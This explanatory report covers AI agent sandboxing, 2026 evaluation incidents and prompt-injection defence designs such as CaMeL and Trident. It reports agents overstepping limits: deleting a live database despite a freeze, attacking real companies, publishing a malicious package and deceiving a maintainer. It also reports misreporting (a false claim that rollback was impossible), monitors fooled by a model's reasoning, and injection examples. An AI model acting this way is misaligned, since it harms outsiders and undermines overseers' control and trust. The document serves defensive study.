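Replit makes an agent that builds apps from written instructions, and it also hosts the finished apps. In July 2025, while the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Evidently no technical limit enforced the freeze, since the deletion still went through.

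At the time, Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Any change the agent made while testing therefore also changed production. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. The app was a demonstration but contained real data, and he estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

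Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases that would prevent such deletions "categorically", The Stack reported. He also promised to improve the rollback system and add a mode in which the agent only plans.

In the system Replit now describes, the agent can change the development database but not the production one. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any changes that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of production. It applies them only after the user approves.

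This separation would have stopped the July deletion because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. However, in most apps the agent can read a regularly updated copy of the live data, so it could still disclose that data. The restriction also protects only the production database that Replit manages, and some apps use an outside database instead. Finally, users can approve a harmful change. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the renaming when publishing, Replit treats the old column as deleted and its live data is lost.

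### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage involving Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and another involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

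Amazon disputed the report and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service, used by customers to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon added that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said that nothing like the other outage had happened within AWS.

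The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, and Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, so neither account is disinterested. They are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment, and a role with too many permissions would explain how it could. Amazon is probably right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage. That is a reason to narrow the role for everyone, but it doesn't make the agent's part in the outage unimportant.

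Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. If Kiro had worked in a sandbox without the role, it couldn't have deleted the live environment, even if the engineer and the reviewer had both missed the danger.

### What the separation costs

Each new capability needs its own exception to the sandbox's policy. NVIDIA's tutorial for its OpenShell sandbox has readers ask Claude Code to push code to GitHub, which the default network policy blocks. Readers then find the cause, change the policy and verify that the push works. A company has to repeat a similar process for every service its agents use, and each exception may open a path to production.

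Some tools don't work properly even after this. Claude Code's GitHub proxy rejects one of GitHub's two main interfaces for programs, so several standard commands for handling proposed code changes fail and the agent has to find another way. Computing power is a smaller concern. Anthropic notes that Firecracker, a lightweight type of virtual machine, can start in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory.

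An agent without a network connection can't install software that nobody anticipated it would need, or check whether an outside payment service is currently failing. Stored copies can replace some network access. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which also reduces its exposure to prompt injection. But an index can't help with a fault that began an hour ago.

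Copies can also behave differently from the live system. Replit's publishing step doesn't transfer triggers, which are actions a database performs automatically when data changes, so a feature that relies on one can work in development and fail in production. Other changes fail only on real data. A rule that every email address must be unique works on an empty test database but not on a live one with duplicates. Similarly, a copy of the slow database with only a thousand rows may be fast even without the missing index. A full copy of the live data would show the fault, but the sandbox would then contain the real customer table, which the company would have to protect against disclosure. Invented data of the same size avoids this, but it must resemble the real data closely enough to reproduce the fault.

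In return, engineers face fewer interruptions. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This may help safety indirectly, since people who click "approve" all day can stop reading what they approve. But the figure doesn't measure safety, because a company could eliminate every prompt by switching prompts off, without adding a sandbox. Anthropic didn't report how many dangerous actions happened before and after the change. To measure safety, researchers have to count the dangerous actions that succeed with and without the sandbox, as some tests of execution gates have done.

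## The 2026 tests in which sandboxed models reached real systems

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can attack computer systems, usually in a simulated network with no internet connection. During these tests in 2026, models from several companies entered the systems of real organisations. Four of the best documented incidents happened at Anthropic, where a misconfiguration had left the simulated network connected to the internet.

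A model is isolated if no route leads out of its environment. Its operators may also tell it, rightly or wrongly, that it is isolated, or instruct it to stay inside, which limits the model only if it obeys. People easily confuse these three conditions. In the Anthropic incidents, only the second was met. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude was not isolated, and nobody had instructed it to leave outside systems alone.

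Anthropic found the incidents because of a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had left a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

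### What happened in Anthropic's tests

All four incidents occurred in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open, and neither noticed. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released versions, because the aim was to measure what they could do.

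The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise. The model couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

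Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages for malware. One of these systems exposed its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its owner's live database.

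An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model then broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files. Eventually it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped the attack.

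The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to end it didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also got into an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

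Nobody stopped any of these runs because of what the model was doing. Anthropic began a review of 141,006 runs on 23 July and found the first three incidents within a day. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. The review missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many other kinds of test, and found no further cases of similar severity.

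### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said it was arguably reasonable for Claude to mistake real systems for simulated ones because it had been told there was no internet, especially since these exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it studied, stopped once it recognised a real target, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

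A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the models' own behaviour. The company's September assessment described biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, since they rested only on Claude's own statements.

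The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its PyPI run, without the rest of the run, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but was much less likely to do so in the middle of the task.

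The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. In some replays, they added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, about as often as before. If the model had acted mainly because it mistakenly believed the target was fake, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

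One result partly supports the July explanation. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Complete certainty that the machine was real therefore deterred the model where strong evidence had not. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These sometimes indicated that the model was treating a system as real while its written reasoning called it simulated. The company considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

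The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would need about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

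Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training for the model's unusually bad behaviour, but it thinks that leaving out one set of tasks probably contributed, and it now regrets that decision. The tasks were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model partly on them, but released a version trained without them because its staff found that one more usable and the tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment.

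The September explanation is better supported than the July one but doesn't entirely replace it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The replays are also weakened by starting partway through runs that already contain harmful behaviour, which may encourage more of it, and by relying on language models for much of the grading. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, so an outside check would be valuable.

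METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks from around early September and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. Its staff have published a report on the OpenAI incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and described agents coordinating through an unauthorised shared message board. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also assessed Anthropic for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but relied solely on the company's own August report, so their review can't serve as an independent investigation of the incidents.

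### Claims, instructions and enforced limits

Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't restrict it. If the claim is false, it can make matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because its computer's clock showed the year 2026. Anthropic accepts that the false claim may have contributed to the models' behaviour.

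An instruction to stay away from the internet can't be false in this way, and it applies whether or not the systems outside are real. Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 run suggest that prohibiting access can make a large difference. In the unmodified replays, the model accessed or attacked the real company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading. A message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, but learning that it had no permission changed its behaviour.

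Instructions can also lose their effect as the model continues to work. The researchers inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The full run had 1,881 actions, so an instruction given only in the opening prompt might have had little influence by the end. But Anthropic tested reminders added partway through, and a model given clear limits from the start might never have begun the plan.

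A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, which had deliberately given agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. The access was meant for downloading tools, but AISI had not told the agents to avoid other uses. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

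AISI points out that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, as intended, but still let them reach the rest of the internet. Calling a test "isolated" therefore means little unless the operator also specifies which systems the agent can't reach.

Correcting the false claim in Anthropic's prompts would probably not have been enough either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the AISI test in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, although the problems were especially prominent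 in Mythos 5. In its summary of the investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### The simulated replication

Seven runs are too few to estimate how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one simulation, the model received a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, on a realistic simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

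These figures are hard to interpret as risks in ordinary use. Another AI system ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear limits. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might behave better in a situation they took to be real. But Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation, so a model's stated belief that nothing is real is not very reassuring.

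All the models faced the same kind of test, so the large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is more informative than any single percentage. But Anthropic warns against using the results to rank its models precisely.

Another set of simulations used ordinary programming and data work instead of hacking exercises. The model couldn't finish its task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate at 70%. Models can therefore try to get past a boundary that blocks their task even when they haven't been asked to attack anything.

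### Which safeguards would have worked

Anthropic also ran its existing safeguards on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode, the system that screens Claude Code's actions, would have blocked two of them. It would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run. In limited replays, Opus 4.7 generally abandoned the real target after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action and was blocked again. Anthropic didn't run enough replays to establish how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

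In the research model's run, auto mode would have denied only 7% of actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked unusually like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is supposed to allow. The same commands can break into a practice machine or a company's server, but a network limit doesn't depend on distinguishing the two.

By contrast, a monitor that reviews records after a run would have flagged the research model's run, mainly because the model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. But it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A company that lets a monitor read an agent's reasoning may want to add a second monitor that doesn't see it.

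### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. The main ones address different failures:

| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is isolated | An open internet connection that nobody knows about |
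| Keep the keys to the model's own service outside the sandbox | An agent finding a key and using it for something else |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | An agent looking beyond its target because no permitted solution exists |
| List what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions | A false claim of isolation, or no stated limits at all |
| Monitor each run and stop it when the agent goes out of scope | Harmful activity that continues for hours before anyone notices |

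Verifying the sandboxes would have dealt most directly with the shared cause of the four incidents. Anthropic wants a sandbox to have no outside connection except to the service that runs the model. It also asks evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This is meant to find flaws that checking the settings would miss, like the one OpenAI's models used. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure, since the model might escape in another run. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends long testing beforehand.

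Keeping keys outside the sandbox follows the same principle as the credential proxies used for coding agents. Credentials inside a test need attention too, since Mythos 5 first reached the internet with login details it found there.

Checking beforehand that a task can be solved would not have prevented every case. The research model's target worked for its first 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target during the run. Evaluators also need to keep the target available and give the agent a working way to give up. In Anthropic's replays, when the research model was told that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. At a later point, after it had spent time considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

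For limits set in the prompt, Anthropic recommends wording such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The change takes almost no effort and makes later investigations easier, because an agent that goes online has clearly disobeyed, whatever it believed about its surroundings. But the model can still disobey, and the fading effect of the reminders is a good reason not to depend on such instructions.

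Real-time monitoring covers cases in which both the sandbox and the instruction have failed. Anthropic's new monitor looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but the company built it after learning of them, so this result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of escape. At AISI, staff ended all the runs within an hour of general security monitoring flagging unusual traffic, but by then the unauthorised activity had been going on for about three days.

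Some tests can't be fully isolated because they need the internet to measure what a capable attacker could do. Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls into its cybersecurity tests. These could, for example, let an agent download the tools it needs without letting it contact their maintainers.

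## Planning in one component and executing in another

A sandbox with no outside access suits analysis, but an agent that sends emails or pays bills needs that access. If it also reads emails from strangers, an attacker can try to exploit it. Structural separation addresses this by dividing the agent into components. One component, which untrusted content cannot influence, decides what the agent will do, and others read the untrusted content and carry out the steps.

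Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, require such designs to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard while it relies on the current kind of language model, so their designs give up some tasks on purpose.

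### Plan mode and read-only mode

Several coding agents have a "plan mode", in which the agent investigates a problem and proposes changes before making any. The name covers quite different mechanisms. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) found that Claude Code's version was little more than a prompt, and could find no other enforcement. The harness repeatedly told the model not to edit anything, but the model still had tools for writing files and apparently used one of them to write the plan.

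According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, and either a second model or the user checks shell commands that could do more than read. These limits don't apply in sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions. Google's Gemini CLI instead removes tools from the agent. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a read-only mode in which the agent can search code and read documentation but can't modify any file except its own plans.

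Removing a tool does limit the agent, but neither product separates planning from untrusted content. The model that writes the plan has already read the project's files and, in Gemini CLI, perhaps GitHub issues and shared documents too. An instruction hidden in one of them can put a harmful step into the plan, which the user then has to notice. After approval, the agent gets its editing tools back and reads more untrusted content as it works. Plan mode is more useful against an overeager agent, since the user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent changes anything.

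### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. Five can be roughly ordered by how much freedom they give the agent. The sixth, context minimisation, deals with a separate problem, malicious text in the user's own request.

An action-selector has the least freedom. The model translates a request into calls from a list that developers wrote in advance, and the results don't go back to the model. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. Instructions hidden in the order have no effect because the model never reads it. For the same reason, the chatbot can't summarise the order. It also can't help with requests that the developers didn't foresee.

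In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. The results can fill in the details of later calls, but they can't add a call or change the order. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and then email John. A malicious calendar entry can't add an email to somebody else, but it can change the message John receives. Attacks can do more harm when the tools are powerful. Even if an agent plans only to find and move files, an attacker might get it to copy confidential ones to a public network drive. The pattern also fails on tasks where one result determines what to do next.

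Map-reduce restricts the data more tightly. A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a constrained answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or a model with tools, then works from the answers. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice. The pattern doesn't suit work that requires reading documents together, such as looking for contradictions between two contracts.

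The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is a more general version of the same idea. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model can use the placeholder in a later call, and the software inserts the real address only when the call runs. Untrusted text can therefore affect the values the agent uses but not which actions it chooses, so the agent can't simply follow instructions in an email.

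In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program in advance that can call tools and quarantined models. Such a program can carry out a request to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, even if the number of messages isn't known at the start. However, it can't deal with situations the model didn't anticipate when writing it.

Context minimisation removes the user's request from the prompt once the system has acted on it. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the request, and has the model write its reply from the search results alone. The discount instruction never reaches the model that writes the reply, but any legitimate details that the search left out are lost too. Context minimisation doesn't help if the search results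 contain an attack.

The choice of pattern depends heavily on the agent's job. In ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found three patterns that suit an email and calendar assistant, but applied only the dual-model pattern to a software engineering agent. They recommend sandboxing for every agent.

### Sending Bob the document

Even a plan that nobody can alter may go wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), who developed a system called CaMeL at Google DeepMind, illustrated this with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting." *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses a version in which the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. The agent has to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. A privileged model can plan all these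 steps without reading the notes.

An attacker can redirect the document without changing any steps in the plan. If the notes are in a shared file, the attacker can add a line telling any AI system that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model reads the line and returns the attacker's address, and the plan sends the document there. Willison had not known about this flaw in his pattern.

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from:

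1. The privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes. It tags them with their source and with who is allowed to read them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address and the document's name. The interpreter records that both came from the notes.
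4. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it in the same way.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A simple policy allows the email only if the recipient is trusted.

The attacker's address came from the notes and isn't a known contact, so CaMeL either blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that an injection reaching the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and that the tags exist to catch altered values.

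This check tests where the address came from, not whether it is correct. If Bob isn't yet a known contact, his real address fails too, and the user has to approve it. The attacker could also change the document's name instead of the address, so that Bob receives a file of salaries. CaMeL would catch this only if the policy also required Bob to have permission to read the file.

The split also helps confidentiality. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be good enough. The company that provides the privileged model would then see the user's request but not the notes or the document.

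### Abstract and concrete planning

A planner normally learns which apps are available by reading their descriptions, and an attacker may have written one of them. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) demonstrated the problem on an earlier system called IsolateGPT. A user wanted fares from two taxi apps, but one app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other, and the planner followed it.

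ACE divides planning into two stages to prevent this. An abstract planner receives the user's request but no information about the installed apps. It invents the tools the task needs, such as a file reader and an email sender, defines their inputs and outputs, and writes a program that uses them. A concrete planner then matches each invented tool to an installed app. It can't change the structure of the program, and it judges each possible match separately so that one app's description can't get another app excluded.

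ACE also checks the finished plan before running it. Data and apps carry labels such as "financial" and "personal", and ACE traces where each piece of data could go, including through loops and conditions. It would reject a plan that passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. During execution, each app runs in its own container and must return the type of data the plan specifies. When the malicious taxi app returned an instruction instead of a fare, ACE reported an error for that app and still displayed the other app's fare.

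Checking a plan before it runs avoids stopping a task halfway, after some of its effects have occurred. But ACE's labels apply to apps, not to individual recipients, so if the email app were cleared to handle Bob's document, checking the labels alone wouldn't catch the wrong address. CaMeL can check the actual address because it waits until the program has one. *CaMeLoT* keeps CaMeL's checks and adds a check of the whole plan before it runs.

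### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel settings. In one task, the agent has to invite a new colleague to Slack using details from a message in somebody's inbox. Researchers plant an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, then measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

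*Trident* (2026), a November paper that introduces a new system of that name, ran several defences on AgentDojo with the same models. FIDES labels data and hides untrusted values from its planner. Progent has a model write rules about which actions the agent may take, and updates them as the agent reads. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where the attack figures assume that the user approves everything the system asks about:

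| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | $0.012 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0% | $0.034 |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.1% | $0.025 |
| FIDES with user approvals | 50.5% | 46.0% | 3.1% | $0.026 |
| Progent | 76.3% | 64.0% | 4.6% | $0.028 |
| Trident | 68.0% | 64.0% | 0.1% | $0.119 |

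CaMeL stopped all 909 attacks, but when there was no attack it completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Other researchers describe a much smaller loss; *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), for example, calls it comparatively modest. The disagreement may come partly from whether the policy checks were switched on. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning them on halves CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, which uses a specially designed programming language to track the origin of every value, did about as well as CaMeL did with the checks off and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Much of CaMeL's loss therefore seems to come from its particular policies rather than from separating the planner from the data.

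The Trident paper compares its own system with rivals, so its results warrant some caution, although it uses the policies that CaMeL's and Progent's developers wrote for AgentDojo.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the undefended agent resisted every attack and completed 86.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 82.4% for Trident and 50.8% for CaMeL. On these figures, a defence only reduces the number of tasks completed. But the attacks in AgentDojo are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting the wording until something works. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, and *Trident* left out the newest models because developers train them to resist this kind of attack. AgentDojo can still show how many fewer tasks an agent completes with a defence, but it has become a poor test of whether a strong model needs one.

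Li and colleagues tested ACE on other benchmarks, so its results aren't directly comparable. On InjecAgent, none of 1,054 attacks succeeded. ACE used the right app in about 84% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The apps in that benchmark are crude simulations, and nobody checked whether the answers were right. In a separate test without attacks, ACE got 80% to 100% of tasks right with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, depending on the type of task.

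### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

An engineer who wants to know why a database is slow can't list the queries in advance, because each one depends on the result of the last. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that agents in changing environments face this problem all the time. In one example, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, and the billing service replies that the address in the plan is no longer in use. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each repair changes the results of the next test.

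AgentDojo contains few tasks like these. Xiang and colleagues count 6 of the 97 as needing a revised plan or policy, while *Trident* uses a broader definition and counts 20 as dependent on the data. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, the content the agent reads determines part of the plan and also contains the attacker's instructions.

CaMeL completed only 7.4% of the ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1, even without an attack. Across all 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a harmless action in 574, and the quarantined model failed to extract the necessary information in another 377. The undefended agent completed far more tasks without an attack, but it carried out the attacker's instructions in 68.1% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and 12.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The objection to fixed plans is right, but letting the agent read everything and replan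 freely isn't safe either.

#### Narrower agents and longer programs

One reply is to accept the restriction for tasks it hardly affects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which steps an email assistant takes. That seems right for a request to send the boss a schedule, but not for a request to sort out whatever the caterer needs.

Another approach is to write programs that anticipate more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. In most of those branches, a model's judgement determines which path the program takes. Xiang and colleagues object that nobody can foresee every error, and that an attacker who controls the data the program receives may be able to choose its branch. *Securing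 Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that many actions on a web page become visible only after earlier clicks, so the planner doesn't have a full list of actions to choose from.

#### Measuring what the planner learns

Trident lets the planner revise its plan, but limits how much information the planner can receive from untrusted content. Suppose a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to deal with the requests in it. The planner never reads the email, and instead sends a quarantined model questions that each have a fixed set of possible answers. Ordinary software counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. Finding out whether the email contains an invoice uses one bit, and finding out which of three approved suppliers sent it uses log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

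The planner then looks up the supplier in the company's own records, and the policy allows a payment only to the account listed there. If the attacker has added a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed, it doesn't affect where the money goes. The amount comes from the email because no trusted record contains it, but the policy caps it. A third model writes the policy for the task before the email is read, and the policy must stay within limits set by an administrator.

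*Trident* proves a bound on the attacker's influence. With the user's request and all other inputs held fixed, if the answers are limited to β bits and the reports of whether each step succeeded are limited to σ bits, then

number of courses of action the attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β + σ)

With a total of 10 bits, for example, the attacker could choose among at most 1,024 sequences of steps. At zero bits, nothing the attacker writes can change the plan. The bound holds even if all three models misbehave, because it depends only on the software that checks them.

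In practice the bound is loose. The median ReplanInject run used between 19 and 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 sequences. A single bit can also select a harmful step that the policy permits. In Trident's main tests, the budgets were too high to have any effect, so the good results came from hiding the text, checking actions against the policy and asking the user.

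Under attack, Trident completed 54% of ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1, 64% with Sonnet 4.5 and 74% with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded. Progent did nearly as well as Trident on AgentDojo, but on ReplanInject up to 42% of attacks on it succeeded when the user approved everything. Progent updates its rules after reading untrusted results, so an attacker can cause it to loosen them.

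FIDES with user approvals completed more tasks than Trident with Sonnet 4.5, 75% compared with 64%. But in 90% of those runs, its planner read text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's review could stop an attack.

Under attack, Trident still completed only 22% to 41% of the 18 tasks in which the content determines which actions to take. Its developers read 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed text that was hidden from it. In most of the others, one of the models made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong record. Some of those mistakes may result indirectly from the design, since a planner that can't see the text is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

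#### Training the model instead

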